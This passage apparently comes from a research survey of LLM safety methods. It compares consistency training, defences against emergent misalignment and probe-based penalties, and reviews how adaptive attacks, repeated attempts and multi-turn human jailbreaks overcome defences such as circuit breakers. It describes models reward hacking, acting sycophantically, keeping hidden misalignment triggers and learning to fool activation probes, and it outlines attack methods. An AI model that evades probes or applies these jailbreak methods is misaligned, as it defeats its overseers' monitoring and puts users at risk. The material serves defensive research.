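In the Llama results, both methods reduced switching on unfamiliar cues by the same amount, but only BCT reduced mentions of the cue. This makes it less likely that mentions fell because training had removed the cue's influence, leaving mostly chance switches with no influence to report. Imran and colleagues agree, however, that their measure can't separate chance from influence. They did not test ACT, but they expect it to reduce mentions too, because it also constrains everything the model represents about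 the prompt.

RMCT used only 64 questions, whereas BCT needed about 2,000 to have a significant effect. But the model had to answer each of the 64 questions 256 times, for a total of over 16,000 sampled answers. However, RMCT doesn't need a clean prompt. If a cue can't be removed from the text, the developer can pull the rates for several versions of the prompt towards their average, or towards the lowest rate. RMCT also works without access to the model's activations.

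### When the clean answer is already bad

All these methods assume the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it gives bad answers to 60% of clean prompts and 40% of wrapped ones, making it perfectly consistent with its clean answers raises the wrapped rate to 60%. Filtering the training pairs, as Irpan and colleagues did for jailbreaks, avoids this.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens without that protection. They first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways: being sycophantic, gaming the tests that scored them (reward hacking), relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, or becoming broadly harmful after training on bad financial advice (emergent misalignment). They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table covers two of these, ACT and BCT, with 20 runs in each cell on models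 of 7 to 20 billion weights. It gives the average change in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points, and the share of runs that improved.

| Bad behaviour | ACT | BCT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Misleading pattern | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

Whether training matched tokens or activations made little difference to the first two behaviours, which both methods strongly reduced. Both made sycophancy worse on average, but only ACT's increase was statistically significant. Africa and Mani attribute the contrast with the earlier sycophancy results to their models already being sycophantic, which meant that the answers to the clean prompts were often sycophantic too. That explanation is plausible in general but fits their own example badly, because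 the clean prompt there only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and gives the model no opinion to agree with.

The study's main text describes BCT as training on a sampled answer, but according to the appendix, it matched the model's predicted probabilities over the ending that the two prompts share. If the appendix is right, this version of BCT is closer to ACT than the usual one is, and the similar results are weaker evidence about the choice between tokens and activations.

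The other five methods train the model on its own selected or revised answers. For methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, Africa and Mani prove that selection makes the model better if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be bad, and worse if they are more likely to be. In the experiments, the scores were almost unrelated to bad behaviour, so selection explained little of the results. Training on a single unselected answer per prompt reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and left sycophancy nearly unchanged. Much of the benefit may therefore come from further fine-tuning on the model's own text, which weakens fragile habits whether or not the training enforces consistency. Africa and Mani did not report such a control for ACT and BCT, which had far larger effects on reward hacking.

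Earlier safety training offers some protection. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but changed it by only −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. But across the study, the average StrongREJECT score for complying with harmful requests still rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who uses consistency training against one fault should therefore measure how often the model already shows that fault on clean prompts, and retest refusals afterwards even if the training data contained no harmful requests.

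## Guiding fine-tuning through the activations

Africa and Mani gave their models bad habits on purpose, but a developer can easily do the same by accident. The training data may include code that passes its tests without solving the problem, and human raters may reward flattery along with good advice. The developer wants the model to learn the skills without these faults, but cleaning up every example is often impractical.

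The usual test case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for example by suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B with four sets of subtly harmful answers, on code, law, medicine and security. The original model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.1% of general questions. Fine-tuning raised that to 4% with the code data and 20–26% with the other three sets.

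### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, steers the model towards the fault while it trains. The steering vector is a persona vector, a direction for a character trait such as malice or sycophancy. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, carry out the method as follows:

1. Write pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for the trait and one ruling it out, and questions likely to bring it out.
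2. Have the original model answer the questions under both instructions. Keep the pairs in which only the first answer shows the trait and both are coherent.
3. Compute the difference of means between the two groups of answers at one layer.
4. Fine-tune with the ordinary token loss while adding a multiple of this vector to the activations at every token.
5. Remove the vector before deployment.

Suppose a model's activation along the malice direction is 0, and the flawed training answers are easiest to predict when it is 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the activation reaches 5. If the developer instead adds a vector that raises the activation to 5 during training, the weights can stay as they are, and the activation returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector. If the vector added 8, fine-tuning would change the weights until they contributed −3, so the deployed model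 would be less malicious than it was before training.

Latent adversarial training also pushes activations towards bad behaviour, but it trains on good answers, so the model learns to resist the push. Preventative steering trains on answers that show the bad behaviour. Because the push already produces that behaviour, the model's weights change less to fit it.

### Removing a concept during training

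Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite and hides the unwanted concept from the model while it trains:

1. Run the original model and a version that has learned the fault on the same text, and record how their activations differ at several layers.
2. Find the few directions along which these differences vary most.
3. Read the passages that activate each direction most strongly, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept. A person or another language model can do this.
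4. Fine-tune with the selected directions removed from the activations.
5. Stop removing them at deployment.

The fourth step uses the same projection as Li and Kasneci's correction of steering vectors, but removes several directions at once. With these directions, at right angles and of length one, as the columns of $Q$, each activation becomes

$$\tilde{h} = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

The removal also applies when the program computes gradients, so training has to lower the loss without using those directions.

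The original method compares the model before and after fine-tuning on the flawed data. Riché and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model in this comparison with one that had learned only the fault from other data, because otherwise some of the directions might represent the skill they wanted to keep.

### Asking for the fault in the prompt

Inoculation prompting is meant to achieve the same effect through text alone. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When every training prompt included an instruction to speak Spanish, the finished model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

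The proposed explanation, as for preventative steering, is that the instruction already makes the model use Spanish, so training does little to build it into the weights. To test this, Tan and colleagues used an instruction whose meaning depended on an invented fact, and it worked only after they had taught the model that fact. A single instruction describing the model as malicious almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three data sets, while the model still learned each narrow task. An instruction that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention the flaws in the code did not help.

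Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper of the same title, trained a small Qwen model only on programs that cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than the original did. They recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the fault in the model before training. In four of five cases, prompts that did so more strongly also tended to work better (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, no prompt brought out the fault in the original model, so the rule could not help. The method can also be brittle, as changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one prompt made it much less effective against sycophancy.

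### Head-to-head results

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting and several other defences. The table gives their results in percent, averaged over the four data sets, with one run for each.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
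| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Loss for leaving the original activations | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| KL penalty for leaving the original predictions | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Adding 5% selected harmless data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

Preventative steering nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, while inoculation prompting removed less than half of it. Inoculation prompting worked better on a 32-billion-parameter model. A loss that kept activations close to their original values made no difference, so a method does not prevent misalignment just because it acts on activations.

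The last column shows how much of the narrow behaviour the model learned. Kaczér and colleagues count a high number as good, because a company that sells fine-tuning wants customers' training to work. By that standard steering makes the results worse, especially on the legal data, where it cut bad answers on the trained subject from 22.7% to 3.9%. A developer who also wants to prevent dangerous legal advice would count that drop as an improvement.

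Steering did not stop the model from learning a harmless task, arithmetic with redefined operators, but the KL penalty did. In reinforcement learning, steering failed badly. Training on maths problems normally raised a small model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a malice vector added during training, final accuracy was only 66.0% at low strength and 38.3% at the strength used in the table. With an inoculation prompt instead, it was 91.0%. Steering probably failed because the model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, and the vector makes those answers worse.

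Steering might also affect refusals, and a test of the targeted trait would not reveal this. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) therefore tests steered models on three safety benchmarks.

Riché and colleagues object to testing whether a model keeps a narrow habit while avoiding a broad one, because any method that limits generalisation will do well on such a test. They built nine tests in which both the wanted and the unwanted trait generalise. In one, the training data gives dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model should learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They also proposed the inoculation adapter, a LoRA adapter trained only on the unwanted trait. It stays attached and frozen while a second adapter learns the task. The developer then discards the first adapter and deploys the second.

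On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and CAFT and a KL penalty did worse. The basic inoculation adapter suppressed the fault strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or steering. A version that learns when to apply the frozen adapter kept about as much of the trait as steering did and suppressed more of the fault. The confidence intervals are wide, so the ranking could change with other tests. The comparison may also be unfair to CAFT, because the researchers changed how it finds its directions.

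The activation methods had a clearer advantage when no prompt could elicit the unwanted behavior. In one test, the model learned to write French in a cipher it had never seen, and the researchers wanted it to learn only the French. Asking for the cipher before training was useless because the model couldn't write it. Across three tests of this kind, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two and the adapters did well in all three.

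### Conditional misalignment

A model can do well on general questions and still be misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of flawed code and ordinary conversations. With 90% flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string. With only 20% flawed code, the rate on the Python-string prompts was still 22.3%. The bad behaviour was as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment, but it appeared only when the prompt resembled the training data. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations after the flawed code did not remove it.

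Inoculation prompting has the same problem. Restoring the training instruction brings back the bad behaviour, but so do harmless instructions with a similar form, and even instructions with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that include reasoning, made this less common but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the defences may still be worthwhile, because they also reduce misbehaviour when the cues are present.

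This matters because inoculation prompting is already in use. Riché and colleagues cite a report that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning, and Dubiński and colleagues say that Anthropic has used it in such training. A developer can compare activations to look for suppressed behaviour that remains. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt recovers more of this behaviour when its activations are closer to those under the training instruction, and that comparing activations predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing texts. Gautam and colleagues followed inoculation with consistency training on output tokens, which brought misalignment close to zero even when the training instruction was restored. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that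 adding the model's self-reports to the training data also reduced misalignment.

Preventative steering should in principle leave fewer triggers, because no user can restore the vector by typing, although a prompt that moves the activations in the same direction might have much the same effect. Riché and colleagues searched for triggers in three of their tests and found that inoculation prompting left many, whereas the basic inoculation adapter left none. They also searched for triggers after preventative steering and CAFT, but they don't single out either method in their discussion, and Dubiński and colleagues tested neither. The selected harmless data that worked so well for Kaczér and colleagues also needs to be tested for triggers, since it is another way of mixing good data with bad.

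### Penalising what a probe reads

Preventative steering and CAFT change the activations but keep the ordinary token loss. A developer can instead make the activations part of the objective by training a probe to recognise the fault and penalising the model when the probe detects it.

In an early version, Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, corrected a flawed reward. The reward models used in RLHF often favour flattery. The researchers trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to give each answer a sycophancy score $S$, and subtracted it from the reward $R$:

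$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

They set $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward between answers to the same prompt. If the standard deviation is 2 for the reward and 3 for the probe score, $\lambda$ is 0.75 × 2 / 3 = 0.5. Suppose a user says they love their own rather weak poem and asks for feedback:

| Answer | Reward | Probe score | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 2 |
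| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gushing praise | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Kind but honest criticism | 4 | −2 | 5 | 8 |
| Curt dismissal | 1 | −4 | 3 | 9 |

The praise scores highest under the original reward, and the honest criticism scores highest with the moderate penalty. With the large penalty, the dismissal scores highest because avoiding flattery counts for more than being useful.

Papadatos and Freedman had a language model write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the feedback more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic under the corrected one. But the language model's weights never changed, so it had no chance to learn to fool the probe.

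*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes in reinforcement learning to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. Two probes find claims in an answer that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and other probes score its retractions and corrections to provide the reward. Computing these rewards cost about $3,800 for 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 to compute them using a stronger model with web search.

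The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model's first answers. Another 13 points came from correcting claims while the system ran, and 35 came from the effect of those corrections on the rest of the answer. With the same monitoring, the original model made roughly 30% fewer false claims, so much of the benefit did not require training on the probes' scores.

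In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on toxic internet comments, with and without a probe penalty. Its rate of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. This three-point difference could be chance, since the test used one run and 100 prompts. The probe was more useful for choosing the better and worse answers for DPO, which cut toxic replies from 23% to 14%. Choosing the answers with an ordinary text classifier worked slightly better, cutting the rate to 11%.

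None of these studies compares probe-based training with preventative steering, CAFT or inoculation prompting on the same data, so their results can't show which a developer should prefer.

### When the probe stops tracking the behaviour

The main objection to training on a probe is that the model may change the activations the probe measures without changing its own behavior. Wehner and Fritz cite several studies in which models learned to evade detectors in this way.

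Suppose harmful answers have an activation of 3, harmless ones have −3, and the probe flags anything above 0. If training subtracts 4 from every activation, the values become −1 and −7 and the probe flags nothing. The later layers can adjust for the shift, so the model may still write the same harmful answers. A newly fitted probe could put its threshold at −4 and detect them again.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on two models that comply with harmful requests. At each step the model answers some prompts, and the training program minimises

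$$L = \operatorname*{mean}_t \max\bigl(0,\, 1 + z(h_t)\bigr) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $z(h_t)$ is the probe's reading at token $t$, positive for harm, and the KL term protects the model's ordinary behaviour, as in RepBend and HARC. When the researchers left the probe unchanged, its part of the loss fell to zero while the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they refitted the probe after every update, the model became substantially less harmful and kept most of its general ability.

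Refitted probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest. On 100 prompts that pressured it to contradict its beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The probes had learned from examples of a model instructed to lie, so the benefit carried over to a different kind of dishonesty.

Prasad and colleagues avoided the problem in another way. Their probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model being trained. The model being trained could therefore influence its reward only through its words. It could still have found words that misled the probes, so the researchers also rewarded clear, relevant text and had a separate model check the facts. After training, the model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not improved its reward simply by claiming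 less. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might still teach it to evade the probes.

Wehner and Fritz used a probe only to choose between answers for DPO, which also gives the model no direct gradient for fooling the probe. They then trained new probes on the finished models to see whether toxicity was still detectable. The new probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 after training with one probe, 0.99 after training with ten, and only 0.77 after training with the text classifier. In this one small experiment, training with the text classifier made toxicity harder for new probes to detect than training with probes did.

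Held-out and newly trained probes show whether a fault is still detectable, but they can't show that it is gone. In the experiment with unchanged probes, new probes could still recognise the harmful answers that the model kept writing. A developer therefore also has to test the model's behaviour and read some of its answers. The models trained with refitted harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other replies, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The probe loss penalised harm but did not specify a good answer. The honesty training did not damage the models' answers in this way.

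Probes are most attractive for detecting faults that people can't recognise from the output, but behavioural tests are least reliable for these faults. Refitting the probe doesn't solve this, because it still requires labelled examples of the fault. For hidden dishonesty, a developer may have to use instructed lies as the examples, as in the Qwen3 experiment, and hope that the probe also detects lies the model tells without being instructed to.

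## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

A model in training can learn to evade a fixed probe, and attackers can similarly learn to evade a finished defence, with no limit on their time. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, sees which attempts fail and changes the next one accordingly. But most attack success rates that developers report come from attacks that existed before the defence did.

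### What fixed attack sets miss

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its models against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read. Many defences that did well on the team's fixed test set failed after small changes to the attack. Training Gemini on adversarial examples made it harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but Shi and colleagues don't consider such training enough by itself. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so a defence needs retesting whenever the model changes.

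The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences of four kinds. They broke all 12, most with attack success rates above 90%. The developers of most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

| Kind of defence | Example | Adaptive attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Repeating the user's request after any untrusted text | Above 95% |
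| Training | MetaSecAlign, trained to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Filtering | Four classifiers that screen text | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Secret test | MELON, which checks whether the model takes the same actions without the user's request | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first defence and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Against MELON, a general search that used feedback from the system succeeded three times in four without knowledge of the defence's design. Attackers who knew the design overcame most of the remaining protection.

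These results are weak evidence on whether activation losses are better or worse than token losses. Ten of the 12 defences address prompt injection, circuit breakers are the only one trained with a loss on activations, and latent adversarial training was not tested. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack that seemed most promising for each defence and followed different benchmarks, so they warn against comparing the attack success rates. The filter with the lowest rate, 71%, is not necessarily stronger than a defence with a rate of 100%.

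"The Attacker Moves Second" generally recommends attacks that work directly on text, because it finds current gradient-based searches unreliable. A low success rate for GCG, a gradient-based search that many defence papers use as a main test, is therefore weak evidence of robustness. On a selection of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition succeeded every time. The competition figure pools the efforts of more than 500 people, so it shows that weaknesses exist, but not that a typical attacker would find them.

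How large a budget to allow the attacker is more debatable. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't provide real security if an attacker can overcome it by running a cluster of GPUs for a day. Shi and colleagues accept that no current defence rules out every attack, and value defences that make attacks harder and more expensive. Each position seems right for a different kind of threat. An attacker who wants one recipe for a weapon may well pay for a day of computing, but someone who needs a fresh attack for each of a million targets may not. Developers would help readers assess both threats by reporting the cost of a successful attack next to the success rate.

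### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In its original tests, the rerouted Llama-3 model had an average attack success rate of 3.8%. If every attempt on every request had an independent 3.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^{20} \approx 0.54$$

After 100 attempts it would be 98%. But 3.8% is an average, and the result depends heavily on how the successes are spread across requests. All four rows below have the same average.

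| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8% for every request | 3.8% | 54% | 98% |
| 7.6% for half of them, zero for the rest | 3.8% | 40% | 50% |
| 38% for a tenth of them, zero for the rest | 3.8% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for 3.8% of them, zero for the rest | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

If attempts are independent, an even spread always gives the highest total, so 54% is an upper limit. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed it, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. Finding out which row a model resembles requires attacking each request many times and reporting how the success rate grows with the number of attempts.

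Best-of-N attacks send many randomly altered versions of a request and need only one to work. Earlier researchers reported that the attacks' success follows a power law in the number of attempts, and some extrapolated from a hundred attempts to a thousand. Such extrapolation is risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law, and suggests that success only appears to grow faster at large numbers of attempts because the data sets are limited in size.

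To weaken a defence, repeated attempts also have to differ in ways that affect it. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested a filter in front of a model and measured the attackers' success rate with the filter as a fraction of their rate without it. This ratio was 0.56 after one attempt and 0.88 after 100 differently altered prompts, so the filter had lost most of its value. When the attacker instead used a single fixed encoding of each request, the ratio rose only from 0.53 to 0.61, mostly because the model's answers could still vary between attempts. The researchers also built a converter to reduce all variants of a prompt to one standard form before filtering, but it left all 100 variants distinct.

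An attacker can also try several different attacks on the same request, so *MixAT* (2025) counts a defence as having failed on a request if at least one attack in its test suite succeeds. On that measure, the best defence for Zephyr-7B, MixAT's own, let through 12.5% of requests. The published Llama-3 model trained with latent adversarial training was about as robust as MixAT's, but *MixAT* reports being unable to reproduce its performance with the published code. A released model's scores may not carry over to a model that a developer trains with the same method, so developers should test their own.

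### Judges that see harm where there is none

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to record a false success. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers as harmful. If the errors are independent, then after 100 attempts per request the attack will appear to have succeeded on about 63% of requests.

The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that errors of this kind are common. The researchers attacked four open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its description of the ratings fits these counts.) One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances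 to err, so the judge's error rate would probably be lower in a test with single attempts. On data balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

People rated only answers that the first judge had flagged, so the audit can't show how often judges miss real harm. To correct for false alarms, the audit recommends multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that people confirm. If the measured success rate is 40% and people confirm 60% of a sample of flagged answers, the corrected rate is 24%. Requiring several flagged answers for the same request also made the results more reliable.

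An attack's success rate can remain substantial after scoring errors are corrected. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which harmful requests were sent repeatedly without changing a word. A check that only searched for refusal phrases scored the attack as 100% successful, while a language model that assessed the content of the answers put the rate at 50%, and an informal manual review put it at about 42%. By the manual count, more than half of the apparent successes were scoring errors, but repetition alone still produced harmful answers to about two in five requests.

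### Circuit breakers from July 2024 to October 2025

A month after the circuit-breaker paper appeared, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated its test with optimised input embeddings, which the attacker can set to any values, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Improving the search raised the success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% for the rerouted Llama-3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% for the rerouted Mistral. When they also had the model generate 20 answers per request during the search and counted a success if any was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

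The researchers also read samples of the answers themselves. Among 20 randomly chosen answers per model, they found one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful, though other answers to the same request were harmful. Of 20 answers that the judge had marked as safe, three were harmful. The judge therefore probably did not inflate the result.

The same attack reached 100% on three ordinary models, including the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat. Circuit breakers gave no lasting advantage against it, but there is no sign that they introduced a weakness. Because every model ended at 100%, the test can't show whether rerouting slowed the attack. Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding attacks realistic mainly for open-weight models, where the attacker runs the network. They recommend these attacks more widely as a sanity check, because an unrestricted attack on continuous values should succeed,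 and a low score may only mean that the search was poor.

Circuit breakers did very well against a text attack prepared in advance. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write nonsense suffixes of the kind GCG finds. With 200 suffixes per request, this generator succeeded on 95% of 100 test requests against the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat, and on none after circuit breakers were added. On a larger set, it succeeded against circuit breakers on 10 of 520 requests, even though many of those requests had been in its training data. The upper limit from the repetition formula would have been close to 100%, far above these results, so making 200 attempts helps little when the defence blocks them all for the same reason. But the generator had learned only from successes against the undefended model, so the tests measured how well circuit breakers stop old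 attacks. An attacker who could practise on the defended model might have done much better.

Fixed attacks can also make a defence look worse than it is. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports that on 100 fixed GCG prompts, Llama-3 with circuit breakers gave safe answers 65% of the time, compared with 84% for the original model. The 65% figure is a baseline in a paper that promotes a rival method, and an automated judge scored the answers. The paper also describes circuit breakers as mapping harmful inputs to a set refusal direction, which is not how rerouting works. Many other tests found that circuit breakers improved safety against GCG, so this result needs confirmation.

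In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported an adaptive text attack. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model, which saw the defended model's replies and a score for each attempt. The attack had a 100% success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers, and the researchers manually verified their attacks. It needed no access to the weights, so someone could use it on a company's model through an ordinary interface unless the company noticed and blocked the repeated attempts.

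The attacker had 160 attempts at each request, in 32 sessions of five. If one success was enough, an independent 3.8% chance per attempt would produce a 99.8% success rate. The 100% success rate therefore shows that a persistent attacker can defeat circuit breakers, but it doesn't measure how much the learning added or how many more attempts it takes to break a defended model than an ordinary one. Running the same attack on the undefended Llama-3 and plotting success against the number of attempts would answer both questions.

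### People in conversation with the model

All of the automated attacks in the original circuit-breaker tests used a single message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct through a chat window. The testers could not see activations or probabilities, or write the start of the model's reply. Up to three testers worked on each of 240 HarmBench requests, for at most 30 minutes each and without sharing notes. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o judged the answer harmful. The table compares the testers' results with those of six automated attacks, counting a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

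| Defence | What the loss applies to | Six automated attacks | Human testers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representation rerouting | Activations | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | Tokens, under perturbed activations | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | Tokens | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | Several methods combined | 0% in its developers' tests | 70.4% |

DeRTa trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer, much like the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. This training evidently did not stop people from persuading the model to comply. Rerouting resisted attacks best of the four defences. It is the only one of the first three with a loss on activations, but the defences also used different training data, and the study includes only one that relies on token training alone.

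How the defences ranked against automated attacks did not predict how they ranked against human attackers. Cygnet looked safer than plain rerouting in its developers' tests but was easier for people to break. Rerouting and latent adversarial training performed almost equally against the automated attacks but differed by 24 percentage points against people. The testers varied in skill, and not all of them tested every defence, but a gap that large on 240 requests is unlikely to be due to chance.

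Part of rerouting's lead may be due to over-refusal. Testers reported that the rerouted model produced gibberish in response to particular words, even in harmless medical questions, and that they then had to restart the conversation. Successful attacks took a similar average time against all four defences, between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes.

Li and colleagues also tested RMU, the unlearning method with a random activation target, on 43 open-ended questions about dual-use biology. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity, so the researchers let them choose their questions and gave them 240 hours in total. The testers recovered the supposedly removed knowledge more often than the automated attacks did. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six attacks combined and 39.6 points higher than that of the best single attack. It was lower than the testers' success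 rate against any of the HarmBench defences, but this does not show that RMU is the stronger defence, because the questions and grading also differed and a trained biologist might have recovered more.

### Why conversations get past activation defences

About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one message. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied why sending several messages helps. They used an automated version of Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and gradually builds on the model's own replies, and made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original Llama-3 and 54.2% against the rerouted one. Rerouting cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% for one goal but made little difference to most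 of the others.

The researchers then trained a probe to tell harmful from harmless text from the model's activations. It was more than 99% accurate on the single-turn examples from the circuit-breaker data. They applied it to five conversations that had ended in a harmful answer, keeping each answer fixed and varying how much of the preceding conversation they gave the model. The probe classed fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when more of the conversation was included, and in most cases the share dropped sharply with just one earlier exchange. The share rose again when a direct request replaced the conversation.

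This is evidence against a central assumption of circuit breakers, that the activations behind a harmful answer do not depend on how the attacker obtained it. Here the same words had activations closer to those of harmless text because of the text that came before them. If the activations never enter the region that training disrupted, they are not rerouted.

The attack does not seem to depend on the number of turns. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the whole conversation into a single message, the probe's readings hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. Hiding the model's earlier replies from its later computation raised the harmful share in some conversations but had little effect in others. A defence therefore can't rely on counting turns or treating long chats as suspicious. The sample is small, with only five successful attacks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge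 that the probe may respond to some difference other than harmfulness.

### Retraining on conversations, with tokens and with activations

The natural response is to put conversations in the training data. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for several methods in *X-Boundary*, one of the closest comparisons of token and activation losses against this threat. They started from the same 1,680 safe conversations for every method but varied the answers. SFT used refusals, DPO used pairs of refusals and harmful answers, and gradient ascent and circuit breakers used harmful answers.

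Their own method, X-Boundary, adds a term to the circuit-breaker loss. Let $h_r$ be the activation on a refusal in the model under training, and $h_b$ the original model's activation on a helpful answer to a harmless question about a sensitive subject, such as the health effects of a drug. The extra term is

$$L_{\text{separate}} = \max\bigl(0, \cos(h_r, h_b)\bigr)$$

It pushes refusals away from these borderline answers and uses a retain loss to keep the borderline answers where they were. This is meant to separate the two groups, so that rerouting harmful text doesn't also damage nearby harmless text.

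Each cell below shows the average attack success rate over three multi-turn attacks, followed by the average over-refusal rate over four benchmarks, both in percent.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 39.2 / 9.4 | 59.2 / 8.2 | 53.2 / 12.1 |
| SFT | 9.3 / 37.2 | 15.0 / 46.7 | 25.8 / 45.9 |
| DPO | 12.2 / 26.7 | 24.7 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 30.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.3 / 18.6 | 23.7 / 70.4 | 14.3 / 49.0 |
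| Circuit breakers | 9.0 / 34.8 | 11.0 / 31.1 | 12.8 / 45.6 |
| X-Boundary | 9.2 / 14.8 | 13.7 / 11.9 | 14.5 / 19.8 |

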